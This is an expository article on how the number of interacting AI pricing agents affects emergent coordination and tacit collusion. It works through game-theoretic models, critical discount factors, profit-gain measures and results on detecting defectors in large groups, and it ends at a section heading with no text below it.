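# How the number of interacting AI agents affects emergent coordination

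## What coordination among agents is and how it is measured

Agents are coordinated when each agent's choice fits the choices of the others. Drivers who all keep to one side of the road have coordinated, and so have shopkeepers who all keep their prices up. Sometimes somebody arranges the outcome, as when a government passes a traffic law or the managers of rival firms meet and fix a price. Researchers call coordination emergent when nobody arranges it, and the agents instead respond to one another round after round until they settle into a pattern that none of them proposed.

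The best-studied example is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreement or communication. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) uses the OECD's account, in which each competitor picks its own most profitable strategy, but all recognise that their profits depend on one another.

Economists have long expected tacit collusion to become harder as the number of sellers grows, but they based that expectation on firms run by people. Firms now delegate pricing to software that learns by trial and error or reasons in ordinary language, and developers also use groups of such agents for other tasks. This raises the question of whether adding more agents breaks down coordination that nobody designed when the agents are programs. The number effect is the change in the degree of collusion or cooperation as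 players are added. Its size, and perhaps its direction, depends on the type of coordination.

### Coordination with and without temptation

In this example, two sellers can each charge a high price (1.92) or a low one (1.47). The profits below come from the simulated market that most of this research uses. In each cell, the first figure is seller A's profit and the second is seller B's.

| | B charges high | B charges low |
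|---|---|---|
| **A charges high** | 0.34, 0.34 | 0.12, 0.37 |
| **A charges low** | 0.37, 0.12 | 0.22, 0.22 |

A earns more by charging the low price whatever B does: 0.37 rather than 0.34 if B charges the high price, and 0.22 rather than 0.12 if B charges the low one. B faces the same payoffs. But if both charge the low price, each earns 0.22 instead of the 0.34 they would each earn at the high price. A game with this payoff structure is a dilemma, and choosing the individually tempting option is defecting. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the same ranking in their own pricing model. From best to worst for a seller, the outcomes are: undercutting a rival who stays high, joint high prices, joint competition, and staying high while the rival undercuts.

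*Theory of Scene* (2026) includes a simulation of a shared-resource dilemma, in which between 5 and 100 agents draw on a pool that never gets bigger. The pool can bear only a fixed total harvest, so every added agent shrinks the share that each can safely take, and a single agent that empties the pool ruins it for all.

Now compare two drivers who approach each other on a narrow road.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
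|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a pure coordination game, in which neither driver can gain by breaking the pattern. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical note on habits and conventions, uses the same payoffs to introduce the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account of convention. For Lewis, a convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that a convention perpetuates itself because no one has reason to deviate while the others conform. A seller in a collusive market, by contrast, wants the others to keep their prices up while it lowers its own.

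Larger groups can coordinate worse even when no agent is tempted to act against the shared goal. If each agent independently picks the common target with probability *p*, all *N* of them succeed together with probability *p* to the power *N*, as *Theory of Scene* points out. With *p* at 0.95, two agents succeed about 90% of the time, five agents 77% and fifty agents 8%. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) reports the same tendency in experiments where players had a single shared goal and saw feedback only on the group as a whole. Larger groups did worse, whether they were made up of people or language models, and the decline was often steeper for the models.

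Coordination can be helpful or harmful. Sellers who coordinate on high prices gain at buyers' expense, whereas a traffic convention helps nearly everyone. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as separate ways in which groups of AI agents can go wrong. A change in the number of agents that protects buyers from collusion could, in a different setting, leave a team of agents unable to work together.

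### What an added agent could change

An extra player might make coordination impossible, or stop the players from arriving at it, or make it break down sooner once they have.

Whether coordination is possible depends on whether it is an equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing its behavior alone. Keeping right is an equilibrium for two drivers or two million. When two or more sellers set prices only once, joint high prices are not an equilibrium. They can become one when the game repeats, because a seller who undercuts its rivals today may face low prices from them tomorrow. Under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome this way, though the patience required depends on the number of players.

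Agents may fail to reach an equilibrium even when one exists. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, explains that theory identifies the equilibria open to an industry but does not predict which of them will emerge. It gives two reasons why the number of sellers matters. With more sellers, each gets a smaller share of the collusive profit, which weakens the incentive to collude. It is also harder for more sellers to converge, without talking, on the same price and the same division of the market. The report calls this second idea intuitive but notes that economists had written little about it.

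However, coordination can last longer in a larger group. *Convention for One* observes that a person can drop a private habit tomorrow, but a convention as widespread as driving on the right is very hard to change. It also observes that small groups can often start new conventions easily. Adding members might therefore make a convention slower to form but harder to change once it exists. Adding sellers doesn't protect high prices in this way, because each new seller may cut its price.

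Experiments do not always separate whether coordination can be an equilibrium, whether agents reach it, and how long it lasts. When Keppo and colleagues put five language-model sellers in a market, prices had not settled after 1,000 rounds. This is evidence about whether sellers reach stable prices in that time, but it does not show whether high prices could have been an equilibrium for five sellers or how long they would have lasted.

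### Competing on price and on quantity

Economists model rivalry between a few sellers in two main ways. In price competition, or Bertrand competition, each seller sets a price and buyers decide what to buy. If the goods are identical, all buyers go to the cheapest seller, so two sellers are enough to drive the price down to cost, and a third cannot push it lower. If the goods differ somewhat, a seller that charges a little more than its rivals keeps some of its customers, so prices stay above cost even under competition.

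In Cournot competition, each seller decides how much to produce, and the market price falls as total output rises. Sellers collude by holding output back. Suppose the price equals 100 minus total output and production costs nothing. With *n* sellers, the competitive price is 100/(*n* + 1), or about 33 for two sellers, 25 for three and 20 for four. The price that maximises their joint profit is 50 for any number of sellers.

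Both models supply the two benchmarks that measurement needs. The competitive price is the one at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round, known in game theory as the one-round Nash equilibrium. The monopoly price is the one that maximises the sellers' joint profit. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, place observed profit between the profits that go with these two prices:

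profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

All three are profits per seller. A profit gain of 0 means full competition and 1 means perfect collusion.

The profit gain rises faster than the price at first, because a small joint increase near the competitive price loses the sellers few customers. In the two-seller market of *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023), the average price lay 38% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, but two sellers who both charged that price would have a profit gain of about 0.57. The price and profit measures can therefore give quite different numbers for the same market.

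A negative profit gain is also ambiguous, as Lee (2026) points out in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Prices may have fallen below the competitive level, or risen so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying. Lee therefore also reports a price index. Small positive values can mislead too. The programs that Calvano and colleagues tested could choose from only 15 prices, and rounding the competitive price up to the next available one would by itself produce a profit gain of around 0.1.

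Most important, the formula measures how high profits are but not what keeps them high. Calvano and colleagues call high prices collusion only when a scheme of reward and punishment supports them, because sellers that have failed to learn how to compete may also charge too much.

### The standard simulated market

Three kinds of player appear in this research:

- People take part in laboratory experiments.
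- Reinforcement learners are programs that repeat the actions that have paid off in the past; many use Q-learning, which keeps a running score for each action in each situation.
- Language-model agents take their decisions from a large language model, which receives the rules and recent prices as text each round and replies with a new price.

Much of the work on the two kinds of program uses the same market, which makes results easier to compare. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) calls the two-seller version of this market the standard benchmark of the field. Hettich's *Algorithmic Collusion* (2021) extended the simulations to ten sellers and kept the same formula for profit gain.

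In this market each seller offers one product, and buyers divide themselves among the products according to what economists call logit demand. The share of buyers who choose seller *i* is

share of *i* = exp((2 − price of *i*)/0.25) / [1 + sum over all sellers *j* of exp((2 − price of *j*)/0.25)]

The 2 is the quality of every product. The 0.25 sets how sensitive buyers are to price, and a smaller value would make them switch more readily. Each unit costs 1 to supply. The lone 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing, which has a value of 0. This option keeps the monopoly price finite, because buyers leave if all the sellers charge too much. When two sellers both charge 1.47, about 6% of buyers purchase nothing; at 1.92, 27% do.

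Maximizing profit under this demand function gives two pricing rules. For a seller acting alone, the best margin over cost is 0.25 divided by the fraction of buyers it does *not* serve. With more sellers, each has a smaller share, so the margin shrinks towards 0.25 and the competitive price towards 1.25. For sellers acting as one, the best margin is 0.25 divided by the fraction of buyers who buy nothing at all. Each new seller brings a product that attracts some of those buyers, so the group can profitably charge more. With three sellers, for example, a price of 2 makes the three products and the outside option equally attractive, so a quarter of buyers choose each. The best margin is then 0.25/0.25 = 1, which matches the price of 2 because the cost is 1.

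Solving both rules numerically for different market sizes gives these benchmarks:

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Profit per seller, competitive | Profit per seller, monopoly | Profit gain if all charge 1.473 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.223 | 0.337 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.370 | 2.000 | 0.120 | 0.250 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.331 | 2.054 | 0.081 | 0.201 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 1.312 | 2.097 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.29 |
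| 10 | 1.278 | 2.233 | 0.028 | 0.098 | 0.27 |

The prices for two sellers match those in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, and the row for four sellers matches Lee's.

As sellers join, the competitive price falls and the monopoly price rises, so the same price reflects different degrees of collusion in markets of different sizes. A price of 1.473 is the competitive price with two sellers, but with four it yields more than a quarter of the possible gain from collusion. A fall in the average price after a new seller arrives therefore does not prove that collusion has weakened, since fully competitive sellers would also have cut their prices.

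Larger groups also have more to gain by colluding, because monopoly profit is about one and a half times competitive profit with two sellers and about two and a half times with four. But each seller has a strong incentive to undercut the others. Lee calculates that one of four sellers can raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by cutting its price to 1.50 while the others stay at the monopoly level.

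Published studies do not always adjust the competitive benchmark for the number of sellers. Keppo and colleagues compare markets of three, four and five language-model sellers with a competitive price of 1.47, which is correct only for two. Their five sellers ended at an average lowest price of 1.514, which is 3% above 1.47 and suggests almost full competition. Against the correct five-seller benchmark of 1.312, the markup is 15%, and five sellers who all charged 1.514 would have a profit gain of about 0.36. For four sellers, the reported markup of 11% becomes 23%, about the same as for two, but the average prices still imply that profit gain drops from roughly 0.9 with two sellers to 0.57 with four. The number of sellers therefore still has an effect after the correction, but five sellers were considerably further from competition than the published percentage suggests.

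## How each added player raises the reward for undercutting

A seller that cuts its price while its rivals keep theirs high takes customers from all of them. If the goods are identical, a small cut doubles a seller's sales when it has one rival and multiplies them by ten when it has nine. Whether the high price survives depends on how the gain from cutting compares with the profit the seller loses later, once its rivals respond, and adding sellers changes both amounts.

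### The trigger strategy

The usual way to make this comparison comes from *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971). A supergame is a game that the same players repeat. Each seller follows a trigger strategy, charging the high price until any seller cuts its price, and the competitive price forever after. The threat to charge the competitive price is credible because no seller can gain by charging anything else once the others are charging it.

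The comparison uses three profits, each for one seller in one round:

- *C* is the profit when all sellers collude.
- *D* is the profit of a seller that makes the most profitable cut while the others still charge the high price.
- *N* is the profit when all sellers compete.

It also uses the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a seller gives to next round's profit relative to this round's. It can represent the interest rate or the chance of another round. In the experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), for example, the game had a 95% chance of continuing after each round, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.95.

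A seller that keeps to the high price earns *C* in every round, which is worth

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ)

A seller that undercuts earns *D* once and *N* in every later round, which is worth

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN/(1 − δ)

Keeping to the high price pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ turns this condition into C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and rearranging gives

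δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. Sellers with a lower discount factor are less patient and undercut, so the high price is not an equilibrium. The threshold rises with the one-time gain from undercutting, D − C, and falls with the loss in each later round, C − N.

In the standard simulated market with two sellers, *C* is 0.34 and *N* is 0.22. When the rival charges the monopoly price of 1.92, the most profitable cut is to about 1.66, which earns 0.41 and puts the threshold at about 0.39. Some models, including the theoretical model by Keppo and colleagues, allow only a cut all the way to the competitive price. In the simulated market, such a cut earns only 0.37, so this restriction would lower the threshold to about 0.2 and make collusion look easier to sustain than it is.

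The calculation also assumes that the sellers do not know which round will be the last. If they knew, everyone would undercut in that round because there would be no later profit to lose. Undercutting in the round before it would then put no future profit at risk either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give the classic example of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, whose only equilibrium with a fixed number of rounds is defection throughout.

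### Critical discount factors as sellers are added

Under price competition with identical goods, *n* colluding sellers share the monopoly profit equally, so each earns 1/*n* of it. A seller that charges slightly less than the others takes practically all of it for one round. After that the price falls to cost and nobody earns anything. The critical discount factor is therefore

(1 − 1/n)/(1 − 0) = 1 − 1/n

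Ivaldi and colleagues illustrate the effect with a discount factor of 0.60. Two sellers can keep the monopoly price, since they need a discount factor of at least 0.50. Three sellers need at least 0.67, so they must sell at cost.

Quantity competition takes a little more work. Suppose that the price equals *A* minus total output and that production costs nothing. Colluding sellers produce *A*/2 between them and earn C = A²/(4n) each, while competing sellers earn N = A²/(n + 1)² each. When one seller defects, its rivals still produce (n − 1)A/(2n) in total. The defector does best by producing (n + 1)A/(4n), which earns it D = (n + 1)²A²/(16n²). With two sellers, the defector raises its output by half. With ten, it produces five and a half times as much as before. Putting the three profits into the general formula removes *A* and leaves

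critical discount factor = (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n)

There is no such neat formula for the standard simulated market, with its logit demand, but the threshold can be worked out numerically.

| Sellers | Price competition, identical goods | Quantity competition, linear demand | Standard simulated market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
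| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The threshold rises with every added seller in all three markets, but most steeply when the goods are identical and sellers compete on price, because a tiny price cut then captures every customer. In the quantity market, a defector must push down the market price to sell more. In the simulated market, some buyers stay with more expensive products because they prefer them.

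With a discount factor of 0.95, a profit of 1 in every round is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 today. A seller of identical goods therefore gets 20 times its share of the collusive profit if it keeps to the high price and *n* times its share if it undercuts, so collusion remains an equilibrium with up to 20 sellers. The limit is 73 sellers in the quantity market and 91 in the simulated market. Most studies of pricing programs put far fewer sellers in one market. If prices in such a study fall when a third or fourth seller joins, and the programs actually weight the future at 0.95, the threshold cannot be the reason.

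### What happens beyond the limit

With identical goods, 20 sellers can sustain any price up to the monopoly price, but adding a 21st makes every price above cost unsustainable. Ivaldi and colleagues call this all-or-nothing result specific to their simple example. In other markets, sellers too impatient to sustain the monopoly price can often sustain a lower one, because undercutting it is less tempting.

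In the preliminary paper *On Collusion and the Number of Firms*, Coleff and Rubbini (2025) therefore ask how much collusion sellers can sustain at a given level of patience, rather than the usual question of how patient they must be to sustain full collusion. For the quantity market, their formula implies that this amount falls very gradually as sellers are added. With a discount factor of 0.95, full collusion is possible among at most 73 sellers, but 100 sellers can still secure 98% of the possible gain from collusion. Ten sellers with a discount factor of only 0.5, well below the 0.75 they need for full collusion, can secure about 75% of it.

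Sellers might also punish a defector more harshly than by returning to competition. Ivaldi and colleagues mention temporary price wars that push profits below the competitive level, and a European court case about shipping companies that allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a targeted rival. With identical goods and price competition, no harsher punishment exists, because competitive profit is already zero and a seller can always avoid losses by not selling. In the quantity market, a harsher punishment would help small groups most. If a defector could expect to earn nothing afterwards, the threshold for two sellers would fall from 0.53 to 0.11. For ten sellers it would fall only from 0.75 to 0.67, since ten competing sellers already earn very little. At a discount factor of 0.95, the limit would rise from 73 sellers to 77.

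### Why a bigger prize does not cancel the temptation

Coleff and Rubbini argue that economists have neglected how the percentage gain from colluding rather than competing grows with the number of sellers. In their example, the price is 12 minus total output and production is free. Collusion raises each seller's profit by 12.5% when there are two sellers, from $16 to $18, and by 227% when there are eleven, from $1 to $3.27. In dollars, the gain per seller is largest with four sellers.

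To set this gain against the temptation to defect, economists use the Friedman index:

F = (C − N)/(D − C)

Suetens and Potters (2007), in *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot*, describe it as the ratio between the gains from cooperation and the gains from defection. It contains the same information as the critical discount factor. Since D − N is the sum of D − C and C − N,

(D − C)/(D − N) = (D − C)/[(D − C) + (C − N)] = 1/(1 + F)

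If the discount factor reflects only an interest rate *R* per round, it equals 1/(1 + *R*), so the index *F* is the highest interest rate at which collusion holds. With identical goods and price competition, *F* is 1/(*n* − 1). Two sellers can collude at any interest rate up to 100% per round, three at up to 50% and ten at up to 11%.

For the $12 market, the profits work out as follows.

| Sellers | Competitive profit | Collusive profit | Defector's profit | Lost in each later round | Gained once | *F* |
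|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.00 | 18.00 | 20.25 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 12.00 | 16.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5.76 | 9.00 | 14.06 | 3.24 | 5.06 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 7.20 | 12.96 | 3.20 | 5.76 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 3.60 | 10.89 | 2.41 | 7.29 | 0.33 |

Going from two sellers to four makes collusion worth $1.24 more per round to each seller, but it also raises the one-time gain from defecting by $2.81. The index falls from 0.89 to 0.64. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, report the same two values for the standard versions of their experiment. They conclude that a larger market gives firms more incentive both to collude and to deviate. Because the index changes with the number of sellers, they also ran versions that held it fixed. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation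 in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, similarly kept the minimum discount factor constant across group sizes.

The standard simulated market shows a similar pattern. The gain from colluding rises from 0.115 per round with two sellers to 0.130 with three, then drops to 0.071 with ten. The one-time gain from undercutting keeps growing, from 0.074 with two sellers to 0.124 with three and 0.216 with ten.

The critical discount factor already accounts for the larger gain from colluding, and it still rises as sellers are added. That gain matters more when sellers are deciding whether to set up a cartel, because organising one takes money and effort. Coleff and Rubbini suggest that it could help explain why some cartels have had many members. They leave out the costs of coordinating and monitoring a larger group, which they expect to have the opposite effect. Programs that arrive at high prices without any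 agreement have no cartel to organise, so for them the reward for a single price cut matters more.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

The folk theorem shows that groups of any size can cooperate, which may seem to contradict all this. Its exact statement uses the terms "minimax payoff" and "subgame perfect". A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can force on it when it responds as well as it can. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if no player would gain by abandoning its strategy after any history of play, including in the middle of a punishment.

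Fudenberg and Maskin consider any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives every player more than its minimax payoff. They prove that in a two-player game, some subgame-perfect equilibrium yields exactly those averages when the discount factor is close enough to 1. The same holds for three or more players if the set of such combinations has as many dimensions as there are players.

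The extra condition is needed because punishing a defector can lower the punishers' own payoffs, so they need a reason to do it. In the proof, the other players hold a defector to its minimax payoff long enough to wipe out its gain, and afterwards each of them receives a small bonus. The bonus works only if the game allows those players to earn more without the defector earning more too. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which three players always receive identical payoffs. No subgame-perfect equilibrium brings their average payoff below 1/4, however patient they are, although the minimax payoff is 0. Sellers seldom face this problem, because one seller's profit can rise while another's falls, so the theorem usually still applies when a third seller joins a market.

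Friedman proved a narrower result that is enough for collusion. With trigger strategies, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to the one-round equilibrium.

Both results take the number of players as fixed and assume the players are patient enough. To keep their price above cost, ten sellers of identical goods need a discount factor of 0.90, and a thousand need 0.999. The theorem covers both cases because it lets the required patience rise with the number of sellers. The prediction that collusion weakens with numbers comes from holding patience fixed while adding sellers. At a discount factor of 0.95, for example, a thousand sellers cannot keep their price above cost.

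The folk theorem also permits competition. Charging the competitive price in every round, whatever has happened before, is an equilibrium for any number of sellers and any discount factor. Even very small games have many equilibria in between. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) lists 101 different equilibria that arise as the discount factor varies in a market with two sellers, three prices and strategies that depend only on the previous round. The sellers mostly end up at the competitive price in 28 of them, at the middle price in 48 and at the highest price in 25.

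Theorists have begun to study which of these outcomes learning programs reach. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) finds that, in repeated quantity competition, learning can be made to settle on collusion in the long run. For this to happen, the programs must remember enough past rounds, give enough weight to future profits and observe one another with little error. The paper varies the length of memory but not the number of sellers.

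### How well the threshold predicts behaviour

Raising the critical discount factor seems to weaken collusion, at least among people, even when it stays below the sellers' actual discount factor. In theory, such a rise should make no difference, because the critical discount factor only separates markets where collusion is an equilibrium from those where it is not. If sellers have a discount factor of 0.95, for example, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 should not matter. Bruttel (2009), in *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?*, tested this with pairs of people who set prices in a laboratory. They abandoned collusion significantly more often in the version of the game with the higher threshold, although both thresholds were below the actual discount factor. An added seller could therefore weaken collusion well below the limit of 20 or 73 sellers.

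The index is less reliable for comparing different kinds of market. Suetens and Potters reviewed four sets of experiments that included both price and quantity competition. The index was mostly higher under quantity competition, yet people colluded more under price competition in nearly every comparison. The index is safer for comparing the same market with different numbers of sellers.

Ivaldi and colleagues also show that collusion is easier when sellers can change their prices more often, because a seller that undercuts the others profits for a shorter time before they retaliate. At an annual interest rate of 5%, collusion among sellers of identical goods is an equilibrium with up to 21 sellers if they set prices once a year, but the limit rises to more than 7,000 if they set prices every day. For software that reprices daily or faster, impatience alone would hardly ever rule out collusion.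 But this assumes that rivals see each cut and respond the next day, which is less certain in a market with many sellers.

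## Why a defector is harder to detect and punish in a large group

The calculations so far assumed that every seller sees a price cut at once and responds in the next round. Suppose instead that a cut stays hidden for *k* rounds. With identical goods and price competition, the seller that undercuts then takes the whole monopoly profit *k* times before the price falls to cost. Keeping to the high price pays only if

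δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n

With a discount factor of 0.95, the maximum number of sellers that can sustain collusion falls from 20 to 10 if an undercutter profits for two rounds before its rivals respond, to 4 if it profits for five rounds, and to 2 if it profits for ten. Slow detection therefore makes collusion harder to sustain in a group of any size, and there are reasons to expect detection to become slower or less certain as more sellers join.

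### Secret price cuts

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated collusion as a problem of policing. Rivals quickly match an open price cut, so a cheating seller discounts in secret, and the others have to infer the discounts from the customers they lose. But customers also switch for other reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to a game with a possibly loaded die. Losing 20 rounds out of 50 when 15 is normal could be bad luck, but over 1,000 rounds, losing 400 when 300 is normal could not be.

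In Stigler's model, each buyer stays with its usual seller with a known probability. A seller suspects a rival if it loses unusually many customers and that rival gains an unusually large share of them. Stigler measures a seller's incentive to cheat by the most it can gain without arousing suspicion. With 100 buyers, 90% of whom normally stay with their seller, a cheat can safely take customers worth about 4 to 6% of its own average sales from each rival. This percentage hardly depends on the number of rivals, but the gains add up across them, so the total is about 4% of average sales with two sellers, 17% with four and 50% with ten.

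Rivals can detect a cheat more easily by pooling their information. If the other nine sellers in the market of ten do this, the cheat's maximum gain falls from 50% to about 29%. Stigler notes that pooling becomes expensive as the number of firms grows, and that one of the firms in the pool may be the cheat.

Secret discounts are also riskier when they go to many buyers. If rivals have a 1% chance of hearing about any one discount, they have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of hearing about at least one of 100, and are almost certain to hear about at least one of 1,000. Stigler therefore expected cheats to favour a few large buyers. He also expected collusion to work best against governments that open sealed bids in public, because everyone can see who bid what.

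In his own price data, the number of competitors had only a small effect. Newspaper advertising rates were about 5% above average in towns with one evening paper and 5% below in towns with two. Radio advertising rates were about 5% lower in counties with twice as many stations, but he could not clearly distinguish that difference from zero.

### Price wars that nobody caused

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modeled how sellers can collude when they cannot tell cheating from a fall in demand. Sellers choose quantities and see only the market price, which depends on total output and random shifts in demand. They restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger, then all produce competitive quantities for a fixed number of rounds before restricting output again.

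A seller that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. The scheme is an equilibrium if the profit from a little extra output equals the added probability of a price war times the war's cost to the seller. Nobody overproduces in this equilibrium, but price wars still happen because weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger. The sellers know that nobody cheated, but they start the price war anyway because overproducing would carry no risk if they ignored low prices.

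In an example from Green and Porter, prices are set weekly, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of falling below the trigger, and price wars last ten weeks. This produces about one war a year, close to Porter's estimates for a cartel of American railways in the 1880s. Green and Porter thought it logically possible for sellers to arrive at such a scheme without talking, but found an explicit agreement more natural because the scheme is complex and needs close coordination. Programs that collude tacitly would have to learn the same trigger price and the same length of war.

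### How one seller disappears into the noise

In a hypothetical market, demand grows with the number of sellers, *n*. The price is 100 minus the *average* output per seller, plus a random shift in demand with a standard deviation of 5. Production is free, but no seller can make more than 75 units. Colluding sellers make 50 each, which gives an average price of 50 and a profit of 2,500 each. A seller that makes 75 instead lowers the price by 25/*n*.

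Suppose the sellers start a price war whenever the price falls below 41.8. Weak demand alone pushes the price that low in 5% of rounds. The last column below shows how many rounds in a row one seller would have to overproduce for the average price to be two standard errors below 50.

| Sellers | Fall in price | Chance of a price war | Extra profit in the round | Rounds needed to detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
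| 2 | 12.5 | 80% | 313 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 26% | 875 | 4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 13% | 1,063 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 5.5% | 1,231 | 1,600 |

The time needed to detect a defector rises with the square of the number of sellers. With ten sellers, overproducing earns the defector an extra 1,063 and raises the probability of a war by less than 8 percentage points. A war costs each seller 625 per round, so even a ten-round war adds an expected loss of less than 500, which is too small relative to the gain to deter anyone.

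If the sellers could see one another's output, the critical discount factor in this market would never exceed two-thirds. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 would then be patient enough to collude, however many of them there were.

The example depends on each seller being small relative to the market. In the fixed-size quantity market of the previous section, the extra output of a defector with no capacity limit lowers the price by 12.5 with two sellers and by 22.5 with ten, so adding sellers makes a defector easier to notice. But *Self-enforcing collusion in large dynamic markets* (1984) shows that the folk theorem holds as the number of quantity-setting sellers grows without limit only if demand grows at the same rate and the competitive price meets a further condition. The growth in demand that keeps collusion possible can therefore also make defectors harder to detect.

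### When no player can move the signal

Green concluded in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* (1980) that, unless information is extraordinarily precise, firms in a large market are not visible enough to sustain the kind of collusion Stigler described. *Anonymous repeated games with a large number of players and random outcomes* (Sabourian, 1990) extended the idea beyond markets, to games in which a player's payoff depends on its own action and an anonymous overall outcome, meaning one that reflects how many players took each action but not which ones. According to Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's summary of the result in *Large Non-Anonymous Repeated Games*, players in such games behave myopically in every equilibrium, choosing the action with the highest payoff in the current round and ignoring later rounds.

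Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky then dropped the requirement of anonymity. Their analysis depends on whether a player is pivotal, which *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* defines as being able to change the probability of the outcome by more than some threshold. They found that majority rule gives players as much influence as any rule can, and that the number of pivotal players has a fixed limit regardless of group size. If everyone else votes by tossing a coin, one more vote decides the result about 8% of the time when there are 100 other voters and 0.8% of the time when there are 10,000.

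Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, put a number on the temptation that players can resist. They borrowed a measure from research on data privacy, where the aim is to publish statistics that reveal almost nothing about any one person. In its simplest form, the measure is γ, the most that one player's change of action can alter the probability of any public signal. If payoffs in each round lie between 0 and 1, then in every equilibrium no player can gain more than

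η = γ × δ/(1 − δ)

by deviating in a single round. The reason is that a deviation can only be deterred by worse treatment later. All later rounds together are worth at most δ/(1 − δ), and a deviation changes the probability of worse treatment by at most γ. With a discount factor of 0.95, δ/(1 − δ) is 19. If γ is 0.001, players can resist a temptation worth at most 1.9% of the payoff range. Applied to the example market above, the same reasoning rules out full collusion among more than about 230 sellers. This is a generous upper limit, since it assumes the harshest punishment imaginable.

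These results assume that players' patience stays fixed as the group grows and that noise hides individual actions, so they don't apply when players can see a reliable record of who did what.

### Information per player

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, show how much information about its members' actions a group needs to sustain cooperation. They start with a yes-or-no alarm that goes off whenever anyone defects. If nobody ever makes a mistake, this one signal can support cooperation in a group of any size.

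Suppose an alarm sounds whenever at least one player defects, and each player defects by accident 1% of the time. In a group of 100, the alarm sounds in 63% of rounds even if everyone means to cooperate. A deliberate defection affects whether it sounds only if the other 99 players make no mistake, which happens in 37% of rounds. In a group of 1,000, the other players all avoid mistakes in only 0.004% of rounds.

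Their theorem covers any signal, from a single alarm to a full list of actions. It measures the signal by its channel capacity, *C*, the greatest amount of information that it can carry about what the individual players did. For *N* players, every Nash equilibrium satisfies

average temptation ≤ κ × ū × √[ δ/(1 − δ) × C/N ]

The average temptation is what a player could gain per round by deviating, averaged over all players and the course of the game. The range of payoffs in one round is ū, and κ is a constant that depends on how often players make mistakes. When the information per player, *C*/*N*, is small compared with players' impatience, 1 − δ, they can resist only small temptations.

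If the group quadruples in size and the signal stays the same, the bound halves. Players would then need a discount factor of about 0.987, up from 0.95, to restore it. A market price, the level of a shared resource and a team's output are all signals whose capacity stays limited however many people contribute to them. But eBay's ratings give each participant a separate record, so capacity grows in proportion to the group and the bound no longer depends on group size.

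The bound is also nearly the best possible. Sugaya and Wolitzky consider random audits that publicly reveal each player's action with some fixed probability. Under such audits, a folk theorem holds if patience or information exceeds what the bound requires by a factor that grows with the logarithm of *N*.

Knowing who defected helps much less if the only available punishment falls on everyone. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that with collective punishments such as price wars, the patience players need to sustain cooperation, measured by 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, grows exponentially with the size of the group. This holds even if everyone sees exactly what each player did, as long as players sometimes make mistakes. A large group that punishes everyone after a few bad results will do so constantly, whatever any one player does. If it waits for a very bad result, one player's action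 will almost never determine whether it punishes.

Large groups that cooperate tend to punish offenders individually. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers that monitors its members' sales and can fine them or impound their syrup. Ordinary sellers in a shared market can't target one offender this way, since a low price aimed at one rival usually hurts the others too.

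### Enforcement among strangers

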